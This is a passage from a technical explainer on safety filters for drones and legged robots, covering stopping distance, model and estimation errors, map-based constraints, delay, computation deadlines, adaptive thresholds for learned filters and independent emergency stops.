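Even this formula underestimates the stopping distance, because a quadrotor has to tilt back before it can brake. Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, found that a simulated 1-kilogram quadrotor could turn its thrust at about 3 radians per second. If the drone in the example is leaning fully forward, it has to turn through half a radian, which takes about 0.16 seconds and adds about 65 centimetres to the stopping distance.

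Steeper tilts cost more. When the thrust points partly towards the obstacle, Shi and colleagues prove that the stopping formula falls short by at least

(φ − π/2) × closing speed / turning rate

where φ is the angle between the thrust and the direction away from the obstacle. A drone leaning 45 degrees towards an obstacle at 5 metres per second needs at least 1.3 metres more than the formula gives. A barrier function of position and velocity alone cannot include this distance, because two drones with the same position and velocity may be leaning in opposite directions.

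Shi and colleagues therefore added the direction of the last thrust command to the barrier function and imposed the condition at all 20 steps of a two-second plan. Their controller completed every simulated run. With the ordinary stopping formula, it failed in 15 percent of head-on encounters and 25 percent of runs with the goal behind the obstacle. In head-on encounters, the new controller flew a 22 percent longer path and took 30 percent more time than a controller with a simple distance-based barrier, but it took little or no extra time in the other two scenarios. When the team imposed the new condition only on the next step, the drone completed 57 percent of head-on runs, so a filter that checks one command at a time can act too late even with a better formula.

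### Model errors and softened constraints

A predictive filter's guarantee covers every model error up to a stated bound. To find that bound, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared the drone's state after each step with the state their model had predicted. The largest difference was 0.0205 in simulation and 0.1267 in the real experiments. These figures combine errors in metres, metres per second and radians, so they have no single unit. Hardware accounts for only part of the sixfold increase, because the real experiments also used a simpler, linear model and each prediction covered 40 milliseconds instead of 20.

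The real data contained many outliers, so the team set the bound at the average error plus three standard deviations, which came to 0.0515. Some measured errors were more than twice that large, so the proof no longer rules out the drone breaking a limit. The drone may still stay within its limits when an error exceeds the bound, because the filter makes a new plan from the drone's actual state at the next step and the drone may not be close to a limit.

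How often errors exceed such a bound depends on their distribution. If they followed a bell curve, about one step in 740 would exceed it, or one step in every two 15-second flights. Without any assumption about the distribution, the only guarantee is that at most one step in ten does, which allows up to 37 per flight. The outliers suggest that errors exceed the bound more often than they would under a bell curve. A later flight could also produce an error larger than 0.1267, the largest in the sample.

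Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also softened the limits on the drone's state. A softened filter may exceed a limit by an amount s, but pays for it:

minimize (size of the correction) + c₁·s + c₂·s²

subject to: position ≤ limit + s, and s ≥ 0

The same change applies to the limits on speed and tilt. With it, the program can still return a command after an unexpected error has made the original limits impossible to meet. The team found this necessary for successful real flights. However, the filter now penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Large values of c₁ and c₂ keep violations small and rare, and the simulated test flights with the filter on had none.

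Engineers can recover some protection by putting the softened limit well inside the real one, though this leaves the robot less room to move. They can also set the error bound to the largest measured error, but that tightens every limit along the plan and may leave no valid plan in a small room.

### Errors in the estimated position

A filter that receives the wrong position enforces the limit in the wrong place. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) demonstrates this with a Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the earlier experiments. The robot estimated its position from its own motion and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent, an error of up to 72 centimetres after 4 metres. The researchers also shifted the robot's position estimate sideways by 15 centimetres.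 With a standard barrier filter, the robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten trials.

The remedy is a robust margin, which makes the filter assume the worst-case error. Suppose the quadrotor's estimated distance may be wrong by 20 centimetres and its estimated speed by 0.3 metres per second. At an estimated 4 metres per second, the filter must allow for 4.3. Stopping then takes 3.7 metres, so the filter must start braking at an estimated distance of 4.9 metres instead of 4.2. At 4.2 metres, the drone can fly no faster than about 3.6 metres per second.

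In a barrier filter, the margin appears as an extra term ρ:

h′ + α·h ≥ ρ

Choosing ρ is difficult. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced measurement-robust control barrier functions for learned vision systems. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested them on a Segway with a stereo camera in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). Rober and colleagues point out that a valid function of this kind may not exist when the measurement errors are large. Other filters look for one command that is safe at every position the robot might occupy. If the robot could be on either side of a narrow obstacle, a swerve that is safe on one side may cause a collision on the other, and the robot can get stuck.

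Rober and colleagues trained a network to choose the margin ρ from the estimated state and the size of the possible error. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights with large errors, a standard filter violated a constraint in 17.7 percent of flights and the new one in none. The new filter lengthened the average flight only slightly, from 4.50 to 4.56 seconds. On the real Go2, the new filter had no violations in ten trials, while the standard filter had three. With so few trials, that difference could be chance, but the recorded paths show that estimation errors caused all three violations. The team had set the error bound to cover the drift and the shift it had added. An error outside that bound could still cause a collision, and the learned margin has no formal guarantee even inside it.

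The possible error can also change during operation. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, in hardware tests with camera-based position estimates, a fixed margin made the robot brake early and follow its path less accurately. A margin that changed with h but not with the current uncertainty let the robot break its limits. Recalculating the margin from the current uncertainty took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds between commands.

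### Filters on camera-derived maps

A filter also needs the positions of obstacles. *FastBridge* (Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter, July 2026) mapped them with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as many blurry ellipsoids. The laboratory scene had 87,356 ellipsoids, and each one added constraints to the filter.

A blurry ellipsoid has no definite surface, so the team had to choose where each obstacle ends. They drew the boundary one standard deviation from the centre because that matched the real objects best. A boundary containing 99 percent of the blur would be 3.4 times as far out. Boundaries that large would close gaps the drone could safely use, while boundaries that are too small would let it touch real objects. Objects missing from the reconstruction produce no constraint.

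Tscholl and colleagues also examined filters that treat acceleration as the command. The real rate of change of the barrier function is

real h′ = predicted h′ + (sensitivity of h to velocity) · (real acceleration − commanded acceleration)

If the last term is negative enough, the machine violates the barrier condition even though the command satisfied it. In simulation, the difference between actual and commanded acceleration was small below 1 metre per second and grew rapidly with speed. The simple filter still avoided collisions, but with almost no clearance.

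In the hardware test, the team's filter simulated an emergency stop into a hover and could fall back on that stop when the quadratic program had no solution. In four flights of about 36 seconds, the drone stayed at least 17 centimetres from obstacles, but on 2.8 percent of the filter's 4,092 updates it was outside the set of states from which the simulated stop was certain to work. The team attributes this to delay, motor lag and other differences from the model. An extra radius around each ellipsoid compensated for these errors. The flights used a map made from images, but a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so they did not test estimating position from images.

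### Delay and computing time

By the time a command reaches the motors, the machine is no longer in the state that the filter used. In the FastBridge flights, a laptop on the ground ran the filter 20 times a second, and a command typically took effect about 80 milliseconds after the measurement it was based on. A drone flying at 4 metres per second travels 32 centimetres in that time, and another 20 centimetres before the next command replaces the old one.

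Tscholl and colleagues compensated for delay by predicting the drone's state 80 milliseconds ahead and filtering for that state. This works well for a constant delay, but the longest delay they recorded was 153 milliseconds. With that delay, a drone flying at 4 metres per second would be almost 30 centimetres past its predicted position.

A larger margin can cover such variation if the machine has room for it. *Readiness Barrier Functions* (2026) proves a version of this for multirotors that have more rotors than they need and use a filter to keep some control authority in reserve. Raising the required reserve makes up for a delay only if the aircraft normally has that much to spare, so beyond some delay no margin is enough. According to *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026), the extra safety reduces tracking accuracy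 in every filter of this kind.

Even without delay, the machine keeps moving between updates, so a command that was just safe enough can become unsafe before the next one. Engineers can tighten the safety condition slightly to cover the largest possible change between updates, or update the filter more often. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) derives a maximum time between updates for one class of barrier filters.

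*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) reports an experiment on a real quadrotor in which a barrier function chosen to suit periodic updates prevented chattering but excluded a large part of the original safe set. The drone still strayed slightly outside the smaller set for a few steps, which the paper attributes to either model error or the long interval between updates.

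More frequent updates leave less time for each calculation, so a solver can miss its deadline. In December 2025, Mestres and colleagues published a closed-form method that reduces computation by reusing the formula for the last known combination of active constraints. In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, with 72 constraints in total, the method was on average 6.74 times faster than calling a solver at every step. It needed the solver in 112 of 2,000 steps.

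A filter has to meet its deadline at every step, so its average time can be misleading. In those 112 steps, the software first checked the old formula and then ran the solver anyway, so the slowest steps were no faster. These slow steps also occur when the set of active constraints changes, for example when a drone reaches a new obstacle. With few constraints, the software can avoid the solver by trying every combination of them, as Mestres and colleagues did in an aircraft example.

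### Adjusting a learned filter during operation

A learned filter can fail because its safety value is wrong. A fixed switching threshold works only if the errors stay as small as they were when engineers chose the threshold. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates the threshold on recorded data before use. But a new threshold changes which states the robot visits, so the recorded data no longer represent those states.

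Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, published in April, instead adjust the threshold while the robot operates. Their method, ACoFi, uses a critic to predict the safety value Q of the policy's command. One step later, the new camera image allows the software to calculate an updated value R, and the overestimate was

max(Q − R, 0)

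From all past overestimates, the software finds a level q that most of them did not exceed. The policy keeps control only if

Q > q + γ·ε + (1 − γ)·ℓ

where ε is the required safety value, ℓ the current margin and γ the discount factor. Otherwise the learned fallback takes over.

The share of past overestimates that may exceed q also adapts:

new share = old share + λ × (target share − error)

The error is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error of 1 lowers the share by 0.04 and an error of 0 raises it by 0.01. A lower share raises q, so the switch to the fallback happens earlier. After enough errors of 1, q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over regardless of the prediction.

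Huriot and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target whatever the data. If the share also starts at 0.2, the error rate after 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of 20 percent. The proof covers only how often the critic overestimates by more than q, so several errors can still occur in a row, and the fallback may be unsafe too. The updated value R comes from the same network, one step later. If the network leaves out a hazard, as the encoder in the maze experiment left out a block, both values can be wrong in the same way and the method detects no error.

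The team tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using images. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 40% | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 10% | 19.9 | 0.80 |

ACoFi produced far fewer unsafe values than the fixed threshold, and with the looser target it also reached slightly more goals. But with every filter in the table, the car reached less than a quarter of the goals it reached without one. The middle column is based on the learned value, so it does not count actual collisions.

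### Shared sensors and an independent stop

In the Go2 trials, the controller and the filter used the same wrong position estimate. The controller steered towards the real obstacle, and the filter allowed this because the estimate put the obstacle somewhere else. The drone that Zhang and colleagues flew through a forest has a similar weakness, since its policy and filter share one depth camera and one velocity estimate. A filter that relied on the state estimate from MonoRace's drone would also have received wrong values when hard thrust overloaded the accelerometer.

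A fault that affects both the policy and the safety filter can cause most of the crashes. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous command in 1 percent of flights, and the filter fails to stop it in 1 percent of those cases. If the two failures are independent, one flight in 10,000 ends in a crash. Now suppose a sensor fault also makes both fail in 0.2 percent of flights. The crash rate rises to about one in 480, and improving the policy or the filter's calculations hardly changes it.

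An independent stop has its own sensor, simple electronics and way of cutting or overriding the motor commands. For a robot arm, it can be a light barrier that removes power and applies the brakes when someone reaches in. For a drone, it can be a separate rangefinder that triggers braking, or a ground system that tracks the drone and cuts its motors if it leaves a permitted area. Such a stop still works when the camera, the state estimate or the main computer fails. The drone still needs room to brake, so a rangefinder on the quadrotor in the example must trigger at least 3.2 metres from the obstacle, plus the distance the quadrotor covers during the rangefinder's delay.

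Cutting the power is also a much worse option for a drone than for an arm. A drone flying at 4 metres per second, 2 metres above the ground, hits the ground about 2.6 metres further on at more than 7 metres per second if its motors are cut. This can keep it away from people beyond that distance, but it doesn't protect anyone underneath, and every false alarm damages or destroys the drone.
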